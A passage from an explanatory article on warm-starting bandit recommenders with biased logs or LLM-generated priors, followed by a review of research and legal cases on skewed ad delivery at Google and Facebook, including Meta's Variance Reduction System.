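- With every label shifted, the best method was to ignore the warm start. ARROW-CB came slightly behind, and the gap narrowed when the random share rose to 10%.
- With a quarter of the labels shifted, ARROW-CB beat every other method.

ARROW-CB performed best across all ten conditions combined. But the warm-start examples in these tests had full labels, like those an editor might supply by rating every article for a reader. A recommender's log is a poorer starting point because it contains feedback only on the items shown.

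### What the log cannot settle

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, asked whether a learner could benefit from the log when it is accurate and otherwise do as well as a learner that never saw it. In their model, the learner first receives some number of old rewards for each option, drawn from an offline distribution. It then makes T live choices, whose rewards come from an online distribution that may differ. The benchmark is the standard upper-confidence rule, UCB, run on live data alone. They proved that no learner can do both without further information.

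The proof compares two situations that produce the same log. For example, two news sites could have logs that put article B slightly behind article A. The log is right on the first site, but B is now slightly ahead on the second. To beat UCB on the first site, a learner must show B less often than UCB would. Only live displays of B could distinguish the two sites, so the learner keeps showing A on the second site.

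Suppose B trails A by T^(−β) on the first site, with β between 0 and ½. Any learner that improves on UCB there by a factor that grows as a power of T must lose on the order of T^(1−β) on the second site, where UCB loses at most about √T. With β = ¼ and a million visits, those losses are about 32,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A bigger log doesn't help, because even a log that reveals the old click rates exactly doesn't show whether they still apply.

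ARROW-CB needs no extra information, but Cheung and Lyu point out that its guaranteed loss over T visits grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 at a million visits. It gains robustness in exchange for a slower guaranteed rate of learning everywhere.

### Two ceilings on every option

The extra information that Cheung and Lyu add is a number V for each option, an upper limit on how far its old average reward can lie from its live one. Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, uses V to compute two ceilings on an option's live reward. Say the option has N logged displays with average reward b, and n live displays with average reward m. Then

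live ceiling = m + √(2L / n)

warm ceiling = (n·m + N·b) / (n + N) + √(2L / (n + N)) + V × N / (n + N)

where L is a term that grows slowly, with the logarithm of time. The live ceiling ignores the log. The warm ceiling pools old and new data, which shrinks the margin for random noise, and then adds V in proportion to the share of old records in the pool. MIN-UCB takes the smaller ceiling for each option and shows the option whose smaller ceiling is highest.

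If V is valid, both ceilings lie above the option's true live reward with high probability. The smaller one then does too, so a misleading log can't rule out the best option. The algorithm stops choosing an inferior option once either ceiling falls far enough. When the log is good and V is small, the warm ceiling falls first, which reduces exploration. When V is large, the warm ceiling stays high, so the algorithm uses the live ceiling and behaves like plain UCB.

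On the two-article site with the larger log, B has 5,000 logged displays and a logged click rate of 2%. Its true rate is 8%, so the smallest valid V for B is six percentage points. With margins of two standard errors, as before, B's warm ceiling is 2% + 0.4% + 6% = 8.4%. If the engineers know that A's log is accurate, A's warm ceiling is 5.4%, and the site shows B immediately. If they distrust the whole log equally and set V at six points for both articles, A's warm ceiling is 11.4%, so the site starts with A. After about 165 displays, A's live ceiling has dropped to 8.4% and the site switches to B. By then it has lost about five clicks by showing A instead of B.

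The protection depends entirely on V. If the engineers set it at two percentage points for B, B's ceiling is 4.4%. The algorithm uses that ceiling because it is the smaller one, but it is wrong, so the site doesn't show B. Cheung and Lyu mention cross-validation and other statistical methods for estimating V. On a news site, engineers could run a short trial that moves articles at random between positions to measure how much appearing at the foot of the page had reduced clicks. Because of the impossibility result, they can't tune V on the live data as they arrive and still expect to beat UCB.

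### What the regret theorem says

Write Δ(a) for the amount by which option a falls short of the best one. Up to a constant factor, the regret of MIN-UCB is at most the sum, over the inferior options, of

max{ log T / Δ(a) − Sav(a), Δ(a) }

The term log T / Δ(a) is the usual price of finding out with UCB that option a is inferior. The log reduces that price by

Sav(a) = N(a) × Δ(a) × (1 − ω(a) / Δ(a))²

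if ω(a) is smaller than Δ(a), and by nothing otherwise. Here ω(a) is V(a) plus the old average of option a minus its live average. In words, old records of an inferior option are useful only if the allowance for bias is smaller than the gap the learner is trying to detect.

On the two-article site, the inferior option is A, which trails by three points and has 10,000 accurate records. The saving term is 300 if V for A is zero, 133 if it is one point, and zero if it is three points or more. In the last case the records don't help, because the engineers can't rule out an error as large as the difference between the articles. For B, V only has to be large enough to be valid.

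The direction of the error matters as well as its size, because underestimating a poor option helps the learner drop it sooner. If the log had understated A's click rate by one point, with V also at one point, ω would be zero and the saving would return to 300. Cheung and Lyu also proved a nearly matching lower limit on regret, so no reasonable algorithm with the same information can do much better.

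They also proved a bound for the worst case, where the gaps between options may be of any size. In that case, the log improves the rate only if V is small compared with √(K/T), for K options and T steps. With four options and 10,000 steps, √(K/T) is 0.02, in units of the random noise in a single reward. A biased log is therefore less useful when the live phase is long, because live data alone would eventually give more accurate estimates than the log can.

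The MIN-UCB simulations used four options and averaged results over 100 runs. They compared MIN-UCB with plain UCB, a version that always uses the warm ceiling, and an older method that treats old and new data as equivalent. MIN-UCB and the warm-ceiling version both did well when V was tight. When V was loose, MIN-UCB matched plain UCB, while the two methods that always use the old data were less stable. The problems were artificial, and the algorithm was given a V that was valid by design.

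### Biases with a known cause

Sometimes engineers can correct the bias in a log before anyone trains on it, which leaves less for V to cover. Ye, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decisions*, give an example in which a company must decide whether to place an advertisement below a video. People who like videos click on 11% of advertisements below a video and 14% of those without one. For people who don't like videos, the rates are 1% and 4%. Leaving out the video therefore raises the click rate by three percentage points in both groups.

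The log makes the wrong placement look better, because people who like videos see more advertisements below videos and also click more on advertisements in general. In a log of 400 users, advertisements below a video had an average click rate of 8%, and the others 6%. If the company computes the averages separately for users who like videos and users who don't, then weights each group by its share of the population, the rates become 6% and 8%, and it picks the right placement.

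With 10,000 new users and a dollar per click, the best possible revenue is $900. Ye and colleagues computed the expected revenue of four strategies:

| Strategy | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| Follow the raw averages in the log | $674 |
| Follow the corrected averages | $848 |
| Ignore the log and run an A/B test on the first 4,000 users | about $840 |
| Start from the corrected averages and keep learning | $894 |

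The paper's table lists $868.80 for the A/B test, but it also lists a loss of $60.10 against the optimum, which implies $840. The $840 figure is consistent with the test sending about 2,000 users to a placement that is three points worse.

The correction works only because the log records whether each user likes videos.

Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, study logs with gaps, where the old policy never showed some options. Reweighting can't fill these gaps, so their algorithm explores only the missing options live and treats its estimates for well-covered ones as settled. This assumes that rewards have not changed since the log was made. One term in their regret bound grows each time the algorithm relies on a settled estimate, in proportion to the error of those estimates. On the two-article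 site, B's 5,000 records would make it well covered, so the algorithm would fix its estimate of B's click rate at 2%.

### Bias that runs in one direction

Most recommenders learn weights on features that articles share, as the hybrid version of LinUCB does, rather than a separate click rate for every article. Some of the weights learned from a log may be accurate while others are biased. Suppose a site predicts clicks from how well an article's topic suits the reader and how fresh the article is. Its old system always put fresh articles at the top of the page, so the weight learned from the log is too high for freshness but about right for topic. If two candidates are equally fresh, the choice between them depends only on topic, so the logged weights are reliable for making it.

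Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, proved that a learner can't exploit this if all it knows about the error in the weights is that the total is at most ρ. Its worst-case regret is then on the order of the smaller of ρT and √(dT), where d is the number of features, even if it also knows the old weights exactly. Their proof uses three problems with the same log and the same ρ. In one, a fixed choice is optimal throughout, and in the other two the learner must work out the sign of a hidden error.

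They replace the single limit with a "directional bias certificate", a matrix M and a radius ρ that together limit the error separately in each direction. If M's entry for a direction is λ, the error in that direction can be at most ρ/√λ. For the news site, ρ = 0.06 with λ = 144 for topic and λ = 1 for freshness allows an error of up to 0.005 in the topic weight and 0.06 in the freshness weight. A single limit would have to allow 0.06 for both.

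Ellipsoidal-MINUCB uses the same idea as MIN-UCB. It computes two ranges for each article's click rate, one from live data alone and one from pooled data, and widens the second according to the certificate. It keeps the lower of the two upper limits and the higher of the two lower limits. If the certificate is valid, the worst-case guarantee matches that of a standard learner without a log, and it improves when the log covers directions with little bias.

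Engineers rarely have such a certificate, so Han and colleagues also built a version that estimates it during the live phase. It compares the weights learned from the log with those learned from live data so far, and adds both margins of error. Cheung and Lyu's impossibility result limits what this version can gain, because a choice between two unrelated articles is a special case of the linear model. The estimated certificate is wide at first, when there are few live data and the log would be most useful.

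The main simulation used five articles and five features. The live weights put extra emphasis on one feature, and the logged weights put the same emphasis on another. This emphasis was mild, moderate or extreme. Both versions behaved as the theorems predict and fell back towards the ordinary learner when the log did not fit, but the estimating version was more cautious.

### Exploring where the log is unsure

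The methods so far decide how much to believe a log. Chen (2026), in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, takes the belief that the log produces as given and asks which live choices would best resolve the doubt that remains. The method, information-directed sampling, gives each option a score

Δ² / (g + η)

and picks the lowest. Here Δ is the reward that the learner expects to lose by choosing the option, g is the amount of information that it expects to gain, and η is a constant that keeps the score stable.

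One of Chen's experiments shows why this can matter after a warm start. A hidden switch is in one of two positions. A default option pays 1 in either position, a risky option pays 0.2 in one and 2.0 in the other, and a probe pays 0.85 and 1.85 respectively. The probe is never the best choice, but it reveals the switch. After 1,000 offline samples, the learner put the probability that the risky option was better at only 0.66%. Over 500 live steps, the greedy learner and UCB never tested that possibility, and each lost 3.31 on average. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible state of the world according to its probability and acts as if it were true, lost 1.79. Information-directed sampling probed once and lost 0.15. Its advantage would be smaller on a news site, where a single click is far less informative than this probe.

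In another experiment, the log was biased because an old policy with distorted preferences had chosen which options to try. Rewards depended on 128 features. Each learner started from 20, 50 or 100 logged samples and then made 200 live choices among 256 candidates. The table gives the regret (lower is better), averaged over 20 random seeds.

| Warm-start samples | Greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling | Information-directed sampling |
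|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42.85 | 4.80 | 10.64 | 3.57 |
| 50 | 18.90 | 1.94 | 4.73 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.113 | 0.445 | 0.641 |

With 20 samples, information-directed sampling lost about a quarter less than UCB, and with 50 it lost about a seventh less. With 100, it lost more than five times as much as UCB and also more than Thompson sampling. Chen attributes this to the warm start being accurate by then and the constant η, set at 0.5, distorting the trade-off. An engineer would need to know roughly how good the warm start was before choosing this method over UCB.

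In this experiment, a larger log made every learner better, unlike on the two-article site. Chen's old policy chose a skewed set of options, but the log recorded their rewards correctly, so more records gave the learners more accurate information. On the two-article site, every record of B was misleading. Information-directed sampling would not have helped there, because it calculates both expected loss and expected information from the belief produced by the log. After 5,000 bad records, B is rated as poor with little uncertainty.

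### Warm starts from language models

A new service has no log to train on. Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, described users and options to a language model, asked it which option each user would prefer, and trained a contextual bandit on the answers before it served real users. In their test on survey data, this cut early regret by 14% to 20%.

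Other papers vary this method. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) describes a live system for recommending user comments that uses a language model's assessment of each new comment to set a starting belief, equivalent to some number of imaginary clicks and non-clicks. In *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026), the learner does its early exploring on synthetic data, so real users see fewer random choices.

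Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, tested what happens when the invented preferences are wrong. They used three American surveys in which people had chosen between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines, immigration applicants or holiday destinations. Four language models answered the same kind of question, and LinUCB trained on 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 of their answers. It then made live choices, with the real survey responses as feedback. The researchers also deliberately flipped some of the synthetic answers. The table gives the change in regret, relative to a start with no data, for the vaccine survey with answers from GPT-4o.

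| Share of answers flipped | 1,000 synthetic answers | 10,000 synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% lower | 11.5% lower |
| 30% | 4.2% lower | 7.5% lower |
| 40% | 2.2% lower | 3.0% lower |
| 50% | 3.9% higher | 7.8% higher |
| 70% | 7.9% higher | 32.4% higher |

More synthetic data improved a good start and worsened a bad one, as on the two-article site. In the 50% row, each answer had an even chance of being flipped, so the answers carried no information. Starting with 10,000 of them was still worse than starting with none, because LinUCB narrows its uncertainty margins with every record and so explored less, even though these records were noise.

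Bayley and colleagues also replaced some answers with random ones and found that starting with this data was never worse than starting with none, even when they replaced 70% of the answers. They conclude that random errors are mild and that flipped answers are the real danger. The two kinds of error differ partly because, in a choice between two options, a random replacement matches the original half the time, so replacing 70% of the answers reverses only about 35% of them. Flipping about 35% of the answers was harmless too.

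The language models were sometimes wrong on their own. On the holiday survey, a warm start from the model Qwen 3 raised regret by 1.4%, 2.4% and 2.5% for the three data sizes. The first two increases are larger than their margins of error and the third is not, so this is modest evidence of a small harm. On the immigration survey, the gains were close to zero for every model. Answers that the researchers had collected from GPT-3.5 Turbo about nine months earlier gave larger gains than newer answers from a model of the same name.

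They also looked for a measure that would predict the outcome. Based on their theory, they used the distance between the weights that fit the synthetic answers and the weights that fit real people's answers, with errors counting most in the directions where synthetic data are plentiful. On each of the three surveys, this distance ranked the four models in exactly the order of their gains. But its scale varies between surveys. A distance of 62 went with a gain on the vaccine survey, while 29 went with a loss on the holiday survey. Computing it also requires human responses, so a company launching a new service would first have to collect a sample of real choices, and could then use the distance only to rank candidate models.

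Language models can also supply guessed rewards during the live phase. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes a learner that, after each choice, uses a language model to predict the rewards of the options it did not pick. With a poorly framed prompt, regret was higher than for the plain learner, even though the model had relevant knowledge. The proposed remedy weights the guesses by how well calibrated they are and reduces that weight as real data arrive.

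### A fair start with biased users

In all these experiments the live data are right and the starting data may be wrong. Lal, Geyik and Kenthapadi, then at LinkedIn, simulated the reverse case in *Fairness-Aware Online Personalization* (2020). Their system recommends people, as a hiring tool would, and a user accepts or rejects each candidate.

Every candidate belongs to one of two equally large groups and has three features. One feature is unrelated to group. Another is usually higher in the favoured group, and the third is usually higher in the other group by the same amount. A fair user gives equal weight to the two group-linked features when scoring candidates, so the differences cancel and both groups score the same on average. A biased user scores this way only some of the time, and otherwise accepts everyone from the favoured group and rejects everyone from the other.

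The experiment had two stages:

1. The researchers trained a simple linear model, a perceptron, on 1,000 candidates whom a fair user had judged.
2. They put the model in front of a user with a chosen level of bias. For 1,000 rounds it showed the highest-scoring candidate not yet seen, received the response and updated its weights.

They measured skew by dividing the favoured group's share of the top-ranked candidates by its share of the qualified candidates, then taking the natural logarithm. A skew of zero is ideal. If the favoured group made up half of the qualified candidates and 80% of the top ranks, the skew would be 0.47.

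The model stayed as fair as it had started when the user was fair. With a biased user, it learned to put more weight on one group-linked feature and less on the other, even though it never saw which group anyone belonged to. Skew grew with the user's bias, the number of rounds and the learning rate. The model's accuracy also improved, because it became very good at predicting whom a biased user would accept, which the fair starting model had predicted badly.

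One remedy, fair regularisation, first trains a helper model to predict a candidate's group from the other features. Training then penalises the main model whenever its scores correlate with the helper's predictions. A heavier penalty reduced skew towards zero, but accuracy fell back to the level of the starting model. The method also needs group labels for the training data. Using it means deliberately overriding what the user asks for, so it is up to the company to choose the size of the penalty.

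A perceptron doesn't record how much evidence its weights are based on, which is one reason 1,000 biased rounds could undo what it learned from 1,000 fair examples. If the starting data had more lasting influence, the biased user's feedback would have taken longer to change the learner, but the learner would also have taken longer to find article B. The more influence starting data have, the more slowly live data can correct a bad start or spoil a good one. Engineers can't set that influence well without some idea of which source is more reliable.

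This limits what any test of the starting model alone can establish. The model in the experiment was fair by construction and would have passed a check for skew at launch. Whether it stayed fair depended on its users and its learning rate, but such a test gives the same result whether the users are biased or fair. The test could also reject a model that live traffic would correct within about 1,000 requests, as it would on the two-article site with the small log.

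A pre-deployment test can avoid part of this problem by including the update rule. Engineers can run the model against simulated users with several levels of bias and measure skew as it learns, as Lal and colleagues did every 25 rounds. Such a test covers only the kinds of bias its designers think to simulate. It also needs a measure of harm separate from accuracy, because in this experiment the most biased models were also much better than the fair one at predicting what their users would accept.

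## Skewed advertisement delivery on Google and Facebook

In Lal and colleagues' simulation, a model that started out fair became biased by learning from a biased user. Something similar may have happened on Google in 2012. People who searched for someone's name often saw advertisements from companies that sell public records. One of them, Instant Checkmate, used several texts, some neutral and some like "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" Latanya Sweeney of Harvard University saw one of the arrest ads when she searched her own name, although the company's database held no arrest record for her. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) investigated whether such texts appeared more often for names associated with Black people.

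### Names and arrest advertisements

Sweeney began with 63 first names, nearly all from two earlier studies. American parents had given some of them mostly to Black babies (such as DeShawn and Latoya) and the others mostly to white babies (such as Jill and Brad). She then collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names, partly by searching for each first name alongside a degree such as "PhD" and partly from a people-search site. The photographs she found with the names mostly fit the association, with 88% of those for Black-identifying names showing Black people and 96% of those for white-identifying names showing white people.

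Between 24 September and 23 October 2012, she searched for every full name on google.com and on reuters.com, a news site that carried advertisements supplied by Google. She cleared her cookies before each search so that earlier searches would not affect the results. Instant Checkmate had more advertisements in the results than any other company and was the only one to use the word "arrest".

| Site | Type of first name | Instant Checkmate advertisements | Suggesting an arrest |
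|---|---|---|---|
| reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| reuters.com | White-identifying | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| google.com | White-identifying | 66 | 53 (80%) |

Sweeney checked the difference with a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the type of name made no difference. On reuters.com, 291 of the 488 advertisements for Black-identifying names mentioned arrest, compared with about 260 expected. The chi-square value was 14.32, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large less than once in a thousand tries. On google.com the value was 7.71, with a probability below one in a hundred.

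These probabilities are somewhat too small because the test treats every advertisement as independent, but advertisements for the same first name tended to be alike. On reuters.com, advertisements for Dustin, a white-identifying name, used the arrest text 81% of the time, compared with 25% for Imani, a Black-identifying name. With about 60 first names, a few unusual ones can shift the totals.

The test does not measure a larger gap in the google.com figures. Instant Checkmate's advertisements, regardless of wording, appeared about nine times as often per name for the 835 Black-identifying full names in Sweeney's sample as for the 1,349 white-identifying ones.

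### Did clicks create the difference?

An advertiser on Google could submit several texts for the same search. According to Sweeney, all the texts start with equal weight, and Google then gives more weight to those that attract more clicks. This is a bandit problem with clicks as the reward. If people clicked slightly more often on the arrest text when searching for Black-identifying names, but not when searching for white-identifying names, that text would gain more weight for Black-identifying names, even though Google and the advertiser had treated all names alike at the start.

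Sweeney inferred this mechanism without observing it, since she had no access to Google's weights or click records. She also suggested that Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest texts for Black-identifying names, or that Google's method of storing advertisements for quick delivery might have favoured texts it had already loaded. Instant Checkmate's founders told her that they had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names. If they were right, the difference between first names arose after the texts reached Google, which fits the click explanation.

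Other details fit this explanation less well. Instant Checkmate's bids matched exact full names, and few people search for any one full name, so separate weights for each name would be based on only a few clicks. Weights pooled over many names would need some feature that distinguished one group of first names from the other. The choice among one company's texts also cannot explain why its advertisements appeared much more often for Black-identifying names on google.com. That gap must have come from the bids or from Google's decisions about whether to show an advertisement at all.

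If clicks did cause the difference in texts, more exploration would not have removed it, because the clicks themselves would have been prejudiced.

### How Facebook's auction uses predictions

On Facebook, researchers could run the experiment themselves by buying advertisements. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of them. Facebook's advertisers choose an audience and a budget, but Facebook decides who within that audience sees the advertisement. Each time a space becomes free on someone's screen, it holds an auction among the advertisements whose audience includes that person. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

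total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the advertisement. The quality score is a rating of the advertisement's content. Facebook usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose an employer bids $2 per click, and the model predicts that 1% of men and 0.8% of women will click on the job advertisement. Leaving out the quality score, the advertisement is worth 2.0 cents in an auction for a man and 1.6 cents in an auction for a woman. If the strongest competing advertisement is worth 1.8 cents in both, the employer wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. In practice, competing advertisements vary from auction to auction, so delivery is less extreme, but the auction can still turn a small difference in predicted clicks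 into a large difference in who sees the job.

A new advertisement has no clicks of its own, so the model's first predictions for it can draw only on data about the person, the advertisement's content (such as its picture, text and link), and past responses to similar advertisements. Every new advertisement therefore has a warm start, and any skew in those past responses can affect its first auctions.

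### Identical targeting, different audiences

To isolate the effect of Facebook's choices, Ali and colleagues ran advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and bidding strategy, and aimed them at the same audience or at equivalent audiences drawn at random. They paid for advertisements that linked to real sites and took the gender breakdown of viewers from Facebook's reports.

Facebook did not report the race of the people who saw an advertisement, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, they built an audience of about 900,000 white voters from one set of media regions and about 892,000 Black voters from another. Facebook did report delivery by region, so an advertisement shown in the first set had probably reached a white user. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions, and the researchers could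 not assign a race to those.

They advertised 11 kinds of job for 24 hours, with five different pictures for each. The audiences differed greatly:

| Advertisement | Who saw it |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry jobs | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi company jobs | 75% Black |
| Janitor | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |

Rival advertisers could not have caused these differences, because all the job advertisements faced the same competition for the same users. In a separate test of housing advertisements, Ali and colleagues found that the audience ranged from about 51% Black for cheap houses to about 73% Black for luxury rentals, with little skew by gender.

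A racially uneven audience does not by itself prove skew. In the housing test, a plain advertisement that linked to google.com also reached an audience about 72% Black, perhaps because more of the Black voters had accounts that Facebook could match or because the two groups were online at different times. Ali and colleagues therefore counted as skew only differences between advertisements that ran side by side.

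Budget alone also changed the audience. The same advertisement's audience was more than 55% men on the lowest daily budgets and less than 45% men on the highest. Ali and colleagues ran this test because Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had found that their advertisements for science and technology careers reached more men than women, even though women clicked on them more often. Lambrecht and Tucker suspected that women cost more to reach, so low bidders lose the auctions for them. The budget experiment supports that explanation. Better click predictions would not remove this kind of skew, because it comes from what other advertisers are willing to pay.

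### Why the evidence points to the starting model

The job advertisements could have started with balanced delivery and become skewed as men and women clicked at different rates. Ali and colleagues tested this with advertisements for bodybuilding and cosmetics, where they expected a strong effect. With their usual pictures, the bodybuilding advertisements reached an audience that was more than 75% men, and the cosmetics advertisements reached one that was more than 90% women. The researchers collected delivery figures every two minutes and found the skew from the start, before many people could have reacted.

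They then removed the parts of each advertisement and put them back one at a time. With only a link and a blank picture, the bodybuilding advertisement's audience was 48% men and the cosmetics advertisement's was 40%. Adding the headline and text changed little, and adding the picture restored almost all the skew.

In another test, researchers ran both advertisements for six and a half hours and then swapped the pictures. Within an hour the audiences had almost reversed, even though Facebook had already gathered several hours of clicks on each advertisement. Men's and women's click rates did not change significantly, so a change in behaviour does not explain the reversal.

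Ali and colleagues' most telling experiment used pictures that people could not see. They chose five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. Facebook displayed the copies as white squares, which the researchers confirmed by sending the advertisements to themselves, but a program could still read the original pictures in the image files. The text, headline and link were the same in every advertisement.

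When the ads targeted all adult Facebook users in the United States, the "male" pictures reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for the "female" pictures. The invisible copies produced the same split as the visible originals. With smaller audiences built from random phone numbers, the gap was narrower, about 43% against 39%, but still statistically significant. Viewers saw the invisible copies only as white squares, so their clicks could not have created the gap. The most likely cause is an automatic classifier that analyzed each picture and passed a prediction to the auction.

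Facebook probably trained the classifier on past clicks, but outsiders could not inspect the training data. The tests also do not show whether the skew would have faded, since none of the job or housing advertisements ran for longer than a day. It might not have faded quickly. If an advertisement for lumber work reaches 1,000 people and 90% are men, only 100 women see it. At a click rate of 1%, the system gets about one click from a woman, which is not enough to correct a slightly low prediction of how often women click. The system may then use the records of that run to predict responses to the next lumber advertisement, which is the model loop that Pagan and colleagues describe.

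The predictions might also be accurate. In *Into the Unknown*, a review of research on this point, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) note that if groups respond to an advertisement at different rates, even a perfect predictor will favour the group that responds more. Ali and colleagues do not claim that every skew is wrong, and they see little legal significance in sending cosmetics advertisements mostly to women. But American law prohibits discrimination in the marketing of housing, jobs and credit, so a job advertisement that is less likely to reach women because women clicked less on similar ones may be unlawful even if the prediction is accurate.

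### Meta's early replies and the 2022 settlement

In March 2019 Facebook agreed, to settle several lawsuits, to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook the same month, partly over the company's own delivery system. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the system caused discrimination. In another case, it argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues call that claim misleading, since their advertisements had reached different audiences despite identical targeting. They also warned that limits on targeting could make the problem worse, because broader audiences let Facebook decide more of who sees an advertisement.

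The US Department of Justice reached a settlement with Facebook's parent company, Meta, in June 2022. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to develop a non-discriminatory alternative. Meta introduced this alternative, the Variance Reduction System, for housing advertisements in 2023 and later extended it to jobs and credit.

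As Imana and colleagues describe it, the system works as follows:

1. It estimates the eligible ratio for each group, such as women. This is the group's share of all advertisements, from any advertiser, that Meta showed to the target audience over the previous 30 days.
2. While the advertisement runs, it measures the delivery ratio, the group's share of the times this advertisement has appeared.
3. It calculates the variance by adding up the differences between the two ratios over all groups and halving the total.
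4. It raises or lowers the bid for particular users to bring the delivery ratio closer to the eligible ratio.

If men and women each receive 50% of the eligible impressions (single displays of an advertisement), an advertisement with 40% of its impressions going to men and 60% to women has a variance of ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Moving a tenth of its impressions from women to men would remove the variance. An advertisement in the same audience, 90% of whose impressions went to men, would have a variance of 0.4.

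Meta uses the gender that users report and estimates race from surname and postcode. The part of the system that adjusts bids gets a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but not the user's gender or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, the outcome is the same as if it had used those characteristics directly.

Under the settlement, 91.7% of housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times must have a variance by gender of no more than 10%, and 81% must meet the same limit by estimated race.

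The system adjusts the bid and leaves the estimated action rate unchanged, so the starting model can go on making the same skewed predictions while the bids offset them. The system also has to measure an advertisement's delivery before correcting it, and in the tests by Imana and colleagues the corrections took effect only after a few hours. An advertisement's first viewers are therefore largely the ones the original model would have picked.

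### What later audits found

An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checks whether Meta meets the targets. Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, the firm recalculates the variance from Meta's summary figures. It cannot run its own advertisements, inspect Meta's internal data or see what advertisers paid, so its review is mostly limited to checking Meta's calculations.

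Imana and colleagues independently tested the Variance Reduction System with pairs of identical advertisements. They labelled one of each pair as a housing advertisement, which switched the system on, and left the other unlabelled. Meta rejects real housing advertisements that lack the label, so they used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead. Each advertisement had a $20 budget for 24 hours and an audience balanced by race and gender. Six advertisements, two characteristics and three separate audiences made 36 pairs.

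- By race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system. With it, the variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15.
- By gender, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system, so there was little left to correct.
- The advertisements with the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more.

The improvement in variance is partly a result of how it was measured. Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the delivery of the advertisements that had the system switched on. Those advertisements were bound to lie close to their own average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the system makes delivery more similar across advertisements, but weaker evidence that delivery matches the true eligible ratios.

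The system reduced skew less for job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advertisement three times under each label. Its audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system, 43% to 44% under the housing label, and 55% to 60% under the job and credit labels. They tested only one advertisement, though it had a large skew to correct.

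Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement's terms. The targets count impressions instead of people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance by gender. The targets also count all advertisements equally, whatever their size. In a sample of political advertisements, which Imana and colleagues assumed to have a spread of sizes similar to that of the advertisements the settlement covers, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all impressions. Meta could leave its largest 19% uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race. Imana and colleagues did not find that Meta had done so.

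The settlement also does not stop Meta from equalising access by reducing it for everyone. In four of six trials with the hair-product advertisement, both groups being compared saw less of it once the system was on.

To test whether the extra cost was avoidable, Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most trials, this reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person, than a single $20 campaign with the Variance Reduction System. Platforms do not allow advertisers in the United States to target housing, job or credit ads by demographic group, so a landlord or employer could not do this themselves, but Meta could split the budget for them.

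### Cases and audits up to 2026

The settlement covered only the United States. The American broadcaster KVIA reported that Global Witness, a campaign group, tested job advertisements in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa and found similar patterns. Facebook showed mechanic jobs mostly to men and preschool teacher jobs mostly to women. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, explained the method in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. She said Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, paired them with gender-neutral words and pictures, and paid to run them on Facebook for about a week.

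In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on a complaint based on this research. It held that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which manages Facebook's advertisements in Europe, had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate by gender and must revise the algorithm. This put the burden of proof on the company that could inspect the system. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Bannor said that Meta acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender to decide who sees an advertisement. The tests had also found differences by age, but the institute did not find age discrimination.

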